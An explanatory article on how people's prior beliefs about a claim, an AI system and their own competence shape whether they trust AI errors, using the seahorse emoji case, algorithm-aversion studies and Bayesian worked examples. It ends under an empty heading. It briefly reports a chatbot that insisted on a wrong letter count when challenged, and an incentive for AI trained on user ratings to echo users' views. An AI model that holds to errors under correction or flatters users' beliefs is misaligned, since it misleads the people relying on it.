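# How people's prior beliefs shape whether they trust or dismiss AI errors

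## What counts as trusting or dismissing an AI error?

When an AI system states something false, some people believe it, some give up on the system, and some barely react. Psychologists and computer scientists study why, and in particular how much the reaction depends on people's prior beliefs. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, trace the subject back to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl described experts who doubted that a simple statistical formula could outdo their own judgment. Many more people are now affected, as about half of US adults use AI chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

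A ChatGPT error from September 2025 shows the range of reactions. Users of Reddit and X were asking ChatGPT whether there is a seahorse emoji, and it wrongly answered that there is. Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026) explains that Unicode, the standard that determines which emoji a phone can display, has never included a seahorse. The only seahorse emoji anyone has found is in the manual of a 1988 Toshiba word processor. Tangermann, in *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire*, got the same wrong answer from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, while Google's AI Mode answered correctly.

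Some people accepted the AI's answer because they remembered the seahorse emoji too. Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* quotes a Reddit user who posted one of these conversations in October 2024, laughed at the "poor bot" for thinking the emoji had ever existed, and said they had thought so too.

Others drew a conclusion about the whole technology. Tangermann took the episode as a reminder that even the most advanced models remain "extremely prone to making huge factual errors". Ordinary users can also generalize from one error. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how people react to chatbot mistakes and apologies, one participant said a single error would not make them angry, but they would probably never use the chatbot again because they would expect more errors.

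A few people looked for a hidden explanation. In the online forum thread *Is there an actual seahorse emoji?*, commenters discussed a "timeline" in which Unicode had added the seahorse in 2019, and who decides which emoji exist. Much of this was a joke, but someone who meant it seriously would take the chatbot's "yes" as accidental evidence of something that the official record no longer shows.

### What a chatbot falsehood is

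Researchers call this kind of falsehood a hallucination. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, defines it as output that looks plausible but contains fabricated or inaccurate information, and that can arise without anyone intending to deceive. Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which write by predicting the likely next word from statistical patterns in their training text. Likely sentences are often true because people write down many true things, but the prediction step doesn't separately check whether they are true. Letting the system search the web helps but doesn't eliminate the problem. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers.

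*llms and the seahorse emoji*, a blog post, raises the possibility that people and models both infer from Unicode's many other sea animals that it also has a seahorse, which it doesn't. If so, a model's mistakes will sometimes match its users' own false beliefs, and users are least able to catch those mistakes.

People look for signs that a human is bluffing, such as hesitation, vague details, a wrong name, or clumsy writing about a subject the person claims to know. An LLM's false sentences are as grammatical and confident as its true ones. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, note that correct and hallucinated answers can match in fluency, confidence and coherence. Without the usual cues, readers have to judge the content, which requires knowing something about the subject or looking it up. It is less certain how much the polished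 prose increases belief; Shao calls the persuasiveness of hallucinations speculative and asks for experiments.

The seahorse emoji error is unusual because it was visible in ChatGPT's answer. ChatGPT had to print the emoji, printed a fish, a horse and a unicorn instead, and began correcting itself. Most false claims aren't exposed this way. *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, a software developer's account, describes a steady stream of new users who came because ChatGPT had told them that the company's product could read ASCII tab, a way of typing out guitar music. The product couldn't, but the company gave in and built the feature.

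### Three prior beliefs

A prior belief, or prior, is what a person thinks before the new information arrives. Three priors matter when an AI gives an answer.

The prior about the claim is how likely the person thinks the statement is to be true before the AI mentions it. Someone who "remembers" the seahorse emoji has a high prior that it exists. The guitar players probably had no firm view on what an unfamiliar product could import, so this prior gave them little reason to doubt the AI.

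The prior about the AI is how accurate, honest or politically slanted the person expects the system to be. People can apply this expectation to the wrong system. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, describes a viral video in which ChatGPT's voice mode counts three e's in "seventeen" and sticks to three after the user objects. The voice had named GPT-6 as its underlying model, but an OpenAI employee then explained that an older model, GPT-Live-1, had done the counting. A viewer who lowered their opinion of GPT-6 because of that video was judging it by a different model's error.

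A person's prior about their own competence is how well they expect to do without help. It can look like an opinion about machines. Logg and colleagues cite extensive research in which people overrate their own judgment and discount advice from other humans too, and they ask whether people who ignore an algorithm trust it too little or trust themselves too much.

Suppose a homeowner rejects a chatbot's estimate of their house's value. They may know that a similar house down the road has just sold for far less, they may think chatbots are bad with numbers, or they may have spent twenty years as an estate agent. The rejection looks the same in each case, so researchers who record only the rejection cannot tell which prior belief produced it.

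### Names for the common patterns

Algorithm aversion means preferring a human judge to an algorithm that is at least as accurate, especially after seeing the algorithm err. Logg and colleagues object that later writers cite the 2015 paper that introduced the term as proof of a general dislike of algorithms, when the paper was about the effect of watching an algorithm fail. They coined the term "algorithm appreciation" for the opposite tendency, which is to give more weight to the same advice when it is said to come from an algorithm rather than a person.

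Automation bias means assuming that a machine's output is correct and paying too little attention to evidence against it. A person who shows algorithm appreciation gives an algorithm's advice a lot of weight but may still look at the evidence.

The remaining two terms apply to information from any source. Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking, interpreting and remembering evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Motivated reasoning is driven by the wish to reach a certain conclusion, such as one that suits one's party. Confirmation bias doesn't require that wish. Few people have a reason to want the seahorse emoji to exist, so a person who searches only for signs of it shows confirmation bias without much of a motive. A voter who accepts a chatbot's false statistic because it makes their party look good also has a motive.

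### Four outcomes, two of them mistakes

An AI answer is right or wrong, and the person accepts or rejects it.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer is right | Good outcome | Under-reliance |
| AI answer is wrong | Over-reliance | Good outcome |

A user makes a mistake only by accepting a wrong answer (over-reliance) or rejecting a right one (under-reliance), so a high rate of acceptance or rejection is not a fault in itself. If an AI answers 75 out of 100 questions correctly, a user who accepts every answer makes 25 mistakes, all over-reliance, and a user who rejects every answer makes 75, all under-reliance. Neither user shows discernment, which means accepting right answers more often than wrong ones.

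*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why discernment should be kept separate from the overall score. The AI in this experiment was right 75% of the time, and the researchers sorted every trial into one of the four outcomes. Participants reached one of the two good outcomes in 61.8% of trials with plain advice, and in 66.9% with the most detailed display, which added explanations and separate advice for each type of input. Despite the higher score, the richer displays did not help participants tell right advice from wrong. Both scores were also below the 75% that participants would have reached by following the AI every time.

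That last figure points to a difficulty with the word "mistake". *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) separates two ways of grading reliance. Outcome grading depends on whether the answer the person accepted was right, while strategy grading depends on whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person would have done alone. By the strategy standard, a novice who defers to a much better adviser acts appropriately even when the adviser is wrong. The paper argues for this standard because outcome grading depends on facts that emerge only afterwards. The outcome still determines whether someone ended up with a false belief, but a false belief doesn't by itself show that the person reasoned badly.

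The Reddit user who already believed in the seahorse did not get that belief from ChatGPT. When a person's first decision matches the AI's advice, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or simply thought the same thing. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts a trial as evidence of reliance only when the two differ.

Researchers have not settled on one way to score reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten compared only the final decision with the advice, ten looked at how people changed their first decision, and two based their scoring on the machine's influence on the person. The Reddit user counts as over-reliant under final-decision scoring but drops out of the data under change-based scoring.

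The first decision is useful for studying priors because it roughly indicates what the person already believed about the claim. Researchers who drop the cases of agreement can also miss an effect of the error, since a wrong answer that confirms a false belief may make the person surer of it. A yes-or-no record won't show that change unless researchers also ask how confident the person is before and after seeing the answer.

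### How studies measure trust

The simplest method is to ask participants to rate how far they trust a system, or how confident they are in its answer, usually on a numbered scale. Other studies have participants make a choice. In one of Logg and colleagues' experiments, people decided whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's estimate or a human's. Researchers can also measure willingness to pay, which is the most a person would pay for the AI's answer. Money makes people take the question seriously, but the price reflects more than trust, because someone who feels sure of their own answer will pay nothing for the AI's, however accurate they think the AI is.

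For numerical questions the standard measure is weight of advice. The participant makes an estimate, sees the advice, and makes a final estimate. Then

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If a participant first estimates 100, receives advice of 140 and then gives a final estimate of 110, they have moved 10 out of a possible 40, so the weight is 10/40 = 0.25. A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. For categorical answers, researchers use the switch fraction, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how often people switch from their first answer to the AI's.

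A weight of 0.25 doesn't measure whether the participant was right to move. They should have moved further if the true value is 140, and not at all if it is 100. A low weight also doesn't show distrust of machines. Logg and colleagues report that people typically move only 30–35% of the way towards advice, although they would generally be more accurate if they averaged their own estimate with that of one randomly chosen adviser (a weight of 0.5). Their experiments therefore give everyone identical advice and change only the label, algorithm or human, so that any difference in weight comes from what participants assume about the source.

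The measure is also undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero. If the participant reacts against the advice and goes from 100 down to 90, the formula gives −0.25, but Logg and colleagues, following common practice, raise negative values to 0. Someone who reacts against the advice therefore gets the same score as someone who ignores it.

Measuring which estimate a person chooses can also give a different result from measuring how much weight they give the AI's. Our participant with a weight of 0.25 took some notice of the AI, but if they had to pick one estimate, they might well keep their own, and researchers would record a complete rejection. Logg and colleagues add that people stick to their intuitive judgments even while admitting that another answer is more likely to be correct.

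### Why stated trust and behaviour part

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes trust as an attitude towards a system under uncertainty, and reliance as a choice about what to do. The two are loosely related. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between participants' answers on a trust questionnaire and their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation, so stated trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. That figure needs some caution because the paper also reports negative correlations within its separate explanation conditions, which are hard to reconcile with the positive overall correlation.

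Part of the gap between trusting AI and using it comes from circumstances. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who rated human teachers as more trustworthy than AI but used AI more, because they could ask it privately, at any hour, without looking foolish. One student who thought AI "terrible at math" said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, but national figures are consistent with it. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, summarised by AI Directory (2026), 51% of Americans said they used AI for research, and 21% said they trusted its information most or almost all of the time.

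People can use a chatbot without accepting its answers. For example, one participant in the *Varied Explanations* study wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

A person's trust in a system at a given moment may predict their next decision better than their general disposition to trust does. Earlier studies found that this general disposition did not predict reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested whether the trust a user reports after one problem is associated with their willingness to switch to the AI's answer on the next.

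Blanchard and colleagues divide a user's response to an AI answer into steps. The user may suspect that the answer is wrong, may try to check it, and may let the result affect the decision. A person can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or reject it without finding the error. All 18 studies in their table examine reliance, but only two examine whether users felt doubt, so in most experiments researchers have to infer doubt from what people finally did.

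## Why do two people read the same AI answer differently?

People who cannot look up an AI's answer can still compare it with what they already believe. If the answer fits, the AI seems to know the subject. If it clashes, either they or the AI must be wrong, and they have to judge how likely each is. A single answer can therefore change both how likely they think the claim is and how reliable they think the AI is. Two people with different prior beliefs about the claim can read the same answer and form different opinions of the AI, even if both reason correctly.

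### A worked example

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose an AI affirms a claim that two users cannot check. Before seeing the answer, user A gave the claim a probability of 0.9, and user B gave it 0.1. Both gave a probability of 0.7 that the AI is reliable. A reliable AI is right 90% of the time, and an unreliable one 50% of the time. These numbers are illustrative.

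If the claim is true, a reliable AI says yes with probability 0.9 and an unreliable one with probability 0.5. The users don't know which kind they have, so they weight the two cases by 0.7 and 0.3:

$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{true}) = 0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.78$$

If the claim is false, a reliable AI says yes only when it errs:

$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{false}) = 0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.22$$

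A and B agree on both figures. They differ in how likely they thought the claim was to begin with, and Bayes' rule combines that prior with the AI's yes:

$$\text{A: } P(\text{true} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.78}{0.9 \times 0.78 + 0.1 \times 0.22} = \frac{0.702}{0.724} \approx 0.97$$

$$\text{B: } P(\text{true} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.78}{0.1 \times 0.78 + 0.9 \times 0.22} = \frac{0.078}{0.276} \approx 0.28$$

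The same yes is also evidence about the AI. A thinks the claim is probably true, so A expects a reliable AI to say yes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. B expects a reliable AI to say yes with probability only 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. An unreliable AI says yes half the time whatever the truth is, so a yes points towards reliability for A and away from it for B:

$$\text{A: } P(\text{reliable} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.82}{0.724} \approx 0.79 \qquad \text{B: } P(\text{reliable} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.18}{0.276} \approx 0.46$$

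| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true, before the answer | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Claim is true, after the answer | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| AI is reliable, before the answer | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| AI is reliable, after the answer | 0.79 | 0.46 |

Both users moved towards the AI's answer, and they now disagree a little less about the claim. They started with the same trust in the AI but ended about a third of the scale apart. If the claim is false, A now believes an error more strongly and trusts the AI more because of it. B still thinks the claim is unlikely and, if it is true, has lost trust in the AI over a correct answer.

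The difference carries over to other subjects. Suppose both users next ask about a claim to which they each assign a probability of 0.5 because they have no view on it. If the AI says the claim is true, A's belief in it rises to 0.82 and B's to 0.68. If a second, unrelated answer again fits A's expectations and clashes with B's as strongly as the first did, their beliefs in the AI's reliability move to 0.86 and 0.23, respectively.

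A and B's priors about the first claim affect how reliable they think the AI is only until they learn whether the claim was true. Both should then put the AI's reliability at 0.32 if the claim was false and 0.81 if it was true.

### Where the model comes from

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) explains slanted news by starting with a reader who cannot tell how good a newspaper is and rates it more highly when its reports match what the reader expected. A newspaper that wants a reputation for accuracy then has a reason to print what its readers already think. It may hold back contrary evidence that it believes to be true, as Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* explains. The model predicts less slant when readers get independent evidence of what happened. An AI company that trains its models on users' ratings could have the same incentive, since users who cannot check an answer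 may give a higher rating to one that agrees with them.

Philosophers came to a similar model through the study of testimony. In Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's version, an unreliable source's reports have no connection with the truth, like those of the unreliable AI in the example. Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere also allow for a source that is wrong more often than right. A listener should treat such a source's support for a claim as evidence against it, much as a buyer might distrust whichever car a used-car dealer recommends. Suppose a user thinks an AI is reliable with probability 0.3 and otherwise right only 10% of the time. If the AI affirms a claim that the user had put at 0.5, the user's belief in it falls to 0.34. Merdes, Von Sydow and Hahn (2020) compared the two models in simulations and found surprising similarities as well as important differences. The distinction matters for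 chatbots because a user who believes that one is censored may take its denial of a claim as a reason to believe the claim.

### Whether people reason this way

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested both halves of the model with short invented scenes. In one, a man named Michael recommends valium for a severe cough. Some participants read that he was a clinical nurse specialist, and others that he was a drug addict. In another version, he gives the more ordinary advice to drink a lot of fluids.

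Participants rated how convincing a claim was on a scale from 0 to 10, learned who had made it, and rated it again. Reliable speakers raised the rating by 1.84 points on average. Unreliable speakers lowered it by 0.72, so participants treated their claims as evidence of the opposite, as Olsson and Angere's model allows. A separate group rated the speaker's reliability before and after reading the claim. Expected claims raised that rating by 0.45 points, and unexpected claims lowered it by 1.12. Most of the results held up when the researchers repeated the study with online workers, but the drop after unexpected claims was only 0.2 points, too uncertain to count for or against the model.

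Asking people to rate a speaker twice may prompt them to change their rating, so Collins and colleagues ran a third experiment that never mentioned reliability. Its 416 participants rated a claim either alone or after reading an unrelated claim by the same speaker. They rated it 0.64 points more convincing after an expected first claim than after an unexpected one. Nobody told them whether the first claim was true, and people in the earlier experiments had not ruled out the unexpected claims, which had average starting ratings of 2.96 and 4.31 out of 10. The participants were judging speakers by what Collins and colleagues call a "likely track record" instead of a real one. Chatbot users who check few of the answers they get also have little real track record to judge by.

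A laboratory experiment at the Toulouse School of Economics gave a much less favourable result. In *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026) tested whether people return to an adviser whose advice matches what everyone already expects. Their 307 participants guessed the colour of a ball drawn from a jar of ten, with six or seven green balls and the rest blue. The cartoon robot advising them was equally likely to be perfect (always right) or defective (right half the time). The first piece of advice in each round was free. Participants then decided whether to pay 5 points for the same robot's advice on a second draw, with a prize of 500 points at stake. They learned how they had done only after the second guess.

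A perfect robot says "green" more often than a defective one because most of the balls are green. With seven green balls in the jar, the chance that the robot is perfect is, by Bayes' rule, 0.58 after it says "green" and 0.38 after it says "blue". Participants should therefore buy again after "green" and save their points after "blue".

Participants bought about as often whether the advice was "green" or "blue", with one robot or two and with six green balls or seven, and willing buyers offered similar prices. Ninety-nine of the participants also estimated how likely the robot was to be perfect. With seven green balls, their average estimate was 4.8 percentage points higher after "green" than after "blue", while Bayes' rule predicts a gap of about 20. With six, there was no significant gap. About half of these participants never changed their estimate in response to the advice, and those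 who gave a robot a higher chance of being perfect were no more likely to buy from it.

Participants' decisions to buy advice had little to do with the robot. Between 22% and 34% of them, depending on the version, always bought all the advice on offer or never bought any. The others tended to repeat their last choice after a correct guess, even though each round had a new robot.

The same participants were fairly good at judging the robot's claims. They generally followed the robot, and did so more readily when it said "green", so they were combining its advice with what they knew about the jar. But they hardly used what the robot said to judge how reliable it was.

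The two sets of experiments may have produced different results because one used more surprising claims. It is odd for a nurse to recommend valium for a cough, but not for a blue ball to come out of a jar with three blue balls in it. The Toulouse participants also had no reason to care which colour came up. Bregolin and colleagues contrast their result with a randomized trial by Schoar and Sun (2024), in which people rated financial advice significantly higher when it agreed with their own views on investing. Those people may have wanted confirmation. If so, the Toulouse result suggests that agreeing with people does little to improve their opinion of an adviser when they have no stake in the answer, and much of the effect elsewhere could come from wanting confirmation. The Toulouse experiment cannot show whether motive or surprise explains the difference, because it removed both.

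### The rival account

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it does not. Each side found the study it agreed with more convincing, and participants reported that their original views had become stronger. "Biased assimilation" now means interpreting new evidence in a way that preserves an existing belief. Economists modelled this uneven treatment of evidence as rational only long after psychologists had described it.

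Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, emphasised the role of goals in reasoning. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, explain that in this theory all reasoning has a goal. A person with an accuracy goal tries to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal tries, perhaps unconsciously, to reach a particular one. User B might have marked the AI down because the claim was improbable, or because B would hate it to be true.

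A formula makes the difference exact. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, writes a motivated reader's trust in a source as Bayes' rule plus one more term. In simplified form:

$$\text{new log odds} = \text{old log odds} + \log\frac{P(\text{message} \mid \text{reliable})}{P(\text{message} \mid \text{unreliable})} + \varphi m$$

The log odds are another way to write the probability that the source is reliable. m is how much the reader wants the message to be true (negative if they want it to be false), and φ is how much that desire affects their reasoning. If φ is zero, the formula is Bayes' rule.

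Suppose a user C also began by thinking the AI reliable with probability 0.7. C had put the claim at 0.5, so a yes from the AI should not change C's opinion of the AI. But C wants the claim to be false. If φm is −1, C's belief in the AI's reliability drops to 0.46, the same as B's. An observer who sees only the drop cannot tell whether it came from sound reasoning, as B's did, or from wanting the claim to be false, as C's did.

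A third account falls between these two, in which people misread evidence without wanting a particular conclusion. In Rabin and Schrag's (1999) model, a person sometimes mistakes evidence against a hypothesis they favour for evidence supporting it, and then updates correctly on what they think they saw. A and B in the worked example agree that the AI said yes, but many real answers are hedged. If a chatbot writes that a treatment "may help some patients, though the evidence is mixed", a believer and a sceptic could each remember it as agreeing with them. Both might then trust the chatbot more, whereas only one of them does in the worked example.

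### Why ordinary evidence does not decide between them

Druckman and McGrath find that nearly all the usual evidence for motivated reasoning about climate change could also have come from people who want only the truth but trust different sources. They call this the observational equivalence problem. Either explanation could account for polarization and for people's preference for like-minded media. Even someone whose views shift away from a message may be reasoning well, if they think the speaker has opposing interests and is addressing somebody else.

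*Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias*, by Manghi, reports a laboratory experiment in which 76 people in Rome judged whether short news items were true. In the last of three phases, they also saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each item was true. Manghi scored how strongly each participant's politics pulled them towards the wrong answer, either by favouring a false story or by disfavouring a true one. Participants were on average 7.8 percentage points more likely to make an error when this pull was strongest than when there was none, and the link between pull and errors was stronger in the phase with the AI's estimates. The AI may not have caused that increase, because the phases always came in the same order and used different news items. Manghi also notes that inattention or uneven scrutiny, and not only motivated reasoning, could produce the overall pattern.

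Researchers disagree partly about what counts as bias. Druckman and McGrath hold that a person with an accuracy goal evaluates new evidence independently of their prior about the claim at issue. By that standard B is biased, because B's low opinion of the AI's answer came entirely from B's prior about the claim, even though B only applied Bayes' rule. Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, point out that calling a way of taking in evidence biased requires a standard for what is unbiased, and that prior opinions may properly play some part. The worked example supports them. An implausible answer is a reason to doubt its source, so a person's trust can depend on their prior, and this does not show that they have a motive.

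### Tests that can separate them

Thaler designed an experiment in which Bayes' rule predicts no change in a source's reputation. In the worked example, the AI's reputation rises if the user gave the claim a probability above 0.5, falls if it was below 0.5, and stays the same at exactly 0.5. Thaler therefore built a claim that each participant would give a probability of 0.5. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions, on topics such as crime and racial discrimination, with a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower than theirs. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and participants estimated how likely it was that the source was truthful.

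Participants considered "higher" and "lower" equally likely, so the message gave them no information about its source. They still rated messages that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that did not. The effect appeared on eight of the nine political topics, and ratings for neutral topics fell in between. A replication a year later gave the same result. Thaler notes that models of purely Bayesian readers with different priors, including Gentzkow and Shapiro's, do not predict any response to such messages.

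This is strong evidence that motive affects whom people trust. People who misstated their midpoint could have produced a similar pattern, but Thaler checked for this and found it an unlikely explanation. But the experiment cannot show how much everyday disagreement comes from motive, because it was designed to exclude cases where people have good reason to doubt a source. In the worked example, priors alone produced a gap of about 33 points between A and B.

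Another approach is to change only the motive. Druckman and McGrath describe an experiment by Bolsen and colleagues in which people read about a US energy law that Democrats, Republicans or nobody had endorsed. The endorsements made no difference to participants who expected to have to justify their position on the law. The others supported the law when their own party endorsed it and opposed the same law when the other party did. A Bayesian who treats a party's endorsement as information should do so whether or not they expect to justify their position, so the result favours motive as the explanation. But some participants were told to justify their party affiliation, and they may have just been expressing support for their party. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, reports that scholars now mostly agree on the need to manipulate motives, and argues that nobody has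 yet done it cleanly.

New issues offer another way to test whether people fit evidence to their existing beliefs or to their political identity. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how values shape beliefs about facts, observes that people have no meaningful prior beliefs about a novel question. Supporters of the two parties should therefore judge the evidence alike if they rely only on existing beliefs, but differ from the start if they rely on political identity. This test is weaker than Thaler's, because people who have never heard of a question may still have views on similar ones, or on whoever is talking about it.

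Researchers can also work out what an unbiased person with the same priors would believe and measure how far participants stray from it. *Bayesian or biased?* did this and found that participants who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the unbiased benchmark. If clever people were better at defending their party's position, these participants should have strayed further in their party's direction, but the study found little sign of that.

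Sincere and motivated doubt call for different remedies. A sincere doubter like B should respond to good evidence that the AI is accurate, but a motivated doubter like C may find a reason to dismiss that evidence too. Two experiments on politics and AI, one on the accuracy of an AI fact-checker and one on warnings about political bias, give more direct evidence of which kind of doubter is common.

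### When a reasonable response does harm

It makes sense to doubt a source that asserts something improbable. As Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) observe, even the most diligent experts sometimes say things that turn out to be false, so a listener has to allow for error. Judging a source by how plausible its claims are works well when the listener's priors are sound. For example, a doctor who knows that a dose is dangerous should trust a chatbot less if it recommends that dose.

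Judging an AI by one's own beliefs works badly for people who are confidently wrong, because those who most need correcting are the most likely to stop listening to whoever corrects them. Suppose a user gives a true claim a probability of only 0.01, and otherwise thinks as A and B do. When the AI affirms the claim, the user's belief in it rises to about 0.03, and their belief in the AI's reliability falls from 0.70 to 0.34. Proof that the AI had made a mistake would have lowered it to 0.32. The user is so sure the claim is false that a correct answer reduces their trust almost as much as a proven mistake would.

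Agreement can also mislead when the user's belief and the AI's answer come from the same source. Suppose A's 0.9 came from a popular web page that was also in the AI's training text. If the AI just repeats the page, its answer would be yes whether the page was right or wrong. The answer adds no evidence, so A should stay at 0.9 for the claim and 0.7 for the AI. But A treats it as an independent opinion and moves to 0.97 and 0.79. A's arithmetic is correct, but the assumption of independence is false, and A has no easy way to discover this. The seahorse emoji may be a similar case, if users heard their own mistaken guess repeated and took it for confirmation.

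Users would correct these mistakes if they found out which answers were right. *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* (Merdes, 2018) gives the example of a pregnancy test, whose reliability people can eventually assess by comparing its predictions with definite results. Users get that kind of feedback when a chatbot writes code that doesn't run. They seldom get it when a chatbot summarizes a historical controversy or explains what causes inflation, so they rely more on their prior beliefs.

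Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang model people who learn how accurate their sources are by comparing the sources' reports with their own reasoning. In the model, small biases in that reasoning can grow into large differences in trust, and people can become overconfident in their own judgment. Disagreements can be about as large among people who see diverse sources as among people who see only sources that share their ideology.

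## Do people distrust machines, or only machines they have seen fail?

In most of the experiments described so far, participants never learned whether the source they were judging was right. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) told many participants after every forecast whether it was right. People who saw how a statistical model performed became less willing to bet on it, although it was more accurate than they were.

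### Five studies of one decision

The 361 participants in Study 1 acted as business school admissions officers. They read eight facts about a real past applicant, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience, and then predicted the student's percentile among classmates on a mix of grades, reputation and career success. A statistical model built from past students' records also predicted these percentiles.

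The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true result after each. Another saw the model's forecasts and the true results, and a third saw the model's forecasts alongside their own. The control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for the next ten applicants. Each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth earned a dollar.

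Participants who had seen the model's forecasts chose it less often than those who had not. On a scale from 1 to 5, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's forecasts. People who had seen only their own forecasts were no less willing to bet on themselves. Their confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.47, compared with 2.70 in the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

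The other studies changed the task, the pay or the rival forecaster.

| Study | Participants | What people forecast | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | Business students' success | The original design |
| 2 | 206 | Business students' success | Everyone saw both forecasters, under one of three pay rules |
| 3a | 410 | US states' rank by air passengers | The model was far better than people |
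| 3b | 1,036 | US states' rank by air passengers | A larger repeat of 3a |
| 4 | 354 | Business students' success | The rival was another person |

Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in the student task and 90–97% more in the airline task. Yet seeing the model perform made people less likely to choose it in all four studies that varied what they saw. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both forecasters perform, and 83% of them saw the model outperform the human, but they were still among the least likely to choose it.

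The evidence is weaker in Study 3a. Among participants who saw the model win, the drop was not significant (p = .111), meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in nine. The researchers had also seen weaker results in similar earlier studies, so they ran Study 3b with more than twice as many people. The drop there was clear (p = .002) but not large. Among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, and a majority (55%) of those who had seen it err still did.

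The loss of confidence was also partly justified. The control group in Study 1 guessed that the model would come within 5 percentiles of the truth 47% of the time, while people who had watched it guessed 28%. The true figure, inferred from the bonuses, was about 18%, so watching the model made people's estimates more accurate. Participants who had seen both forecasters overestimated their own success rate by more, guessing 32% when people actually managed about 14%.

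That same group estimated the model's success rate at 37%, higher than their own, yet tended not to choose it. Across the five studies, Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human.

Study 2 gives more evidence that self-confidence matters. Some participants earned a dollar for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, which is much easier than getting within 5. They were less likely to choose the model than people under the other pay rules. They were no less confident in the model, but they were more confident in themselves (3.20 against 2.67). Their choices alone would look like greater aversion to the algorithm, but the prior belief that had changed was about their own competence.

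In Study 4, seeing the model err also made people more likely to choose a stranger's forecasts over the model's, so self-confidence is not the whole explanation. People seemed more willing to choose the model over a stranger than over themselves, although this compares separate experiments.

### Why one error can sink a machine

Dietvorst and colleagues compare two drivers who lose 20 minutes on a bad detour. The driver who chose the detour on a hunch shrugs off the mistake, while the one who followed a GPS stops trusting the GPS. The second driver isn't necessarily prejudiced against machines, because the same error can be much stronger evidence against a machine than against a person.

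Suppose a user thinks a machine is either sound, in which case it errs on 1% of questions, or broken, in which case it errs on 50%. The user gives a probability of 0.9 that it is sound. Then the machine makes one error:

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.009}{0.059} \approx 0.15$$

Now suppose the user is judging a person, and expects even a sound person to err on 20% of questions:

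$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.18}{0.23} \approx 0.78$$

A reliable machine hardly ever errs, so a user who sees a machine make one error concludes that it is probably broken. One error is little evidence that a person is unreliable, because even reliable people err fairly often. Trust in the machine also recovers more slowly, taking six right answers in a row to return to 0.9, compared with two for trust in the person.

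These priors can even lead someone to prefer the worse forecaster. Suppose the user watches 15 questions, on which the machine errs three times and the person four. By Bayes' rule, the user should now expect the machine to err on about 40% of future questions and the person on about 21%. The user's arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the most likely explanation, that the machine is decent and errs about a fifth of the time. If the user had begun with a probability of 0.8 that the machine was sound, 0.1 that it was decent and 0.1 that it was broken, its expected error rate would also be about 21%.

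A user with no prejudice against machines can still reject a good one after it makes a mistake if they believed that useful machines don't make mistakes.

### Do people expect machines to be nearly perfect?

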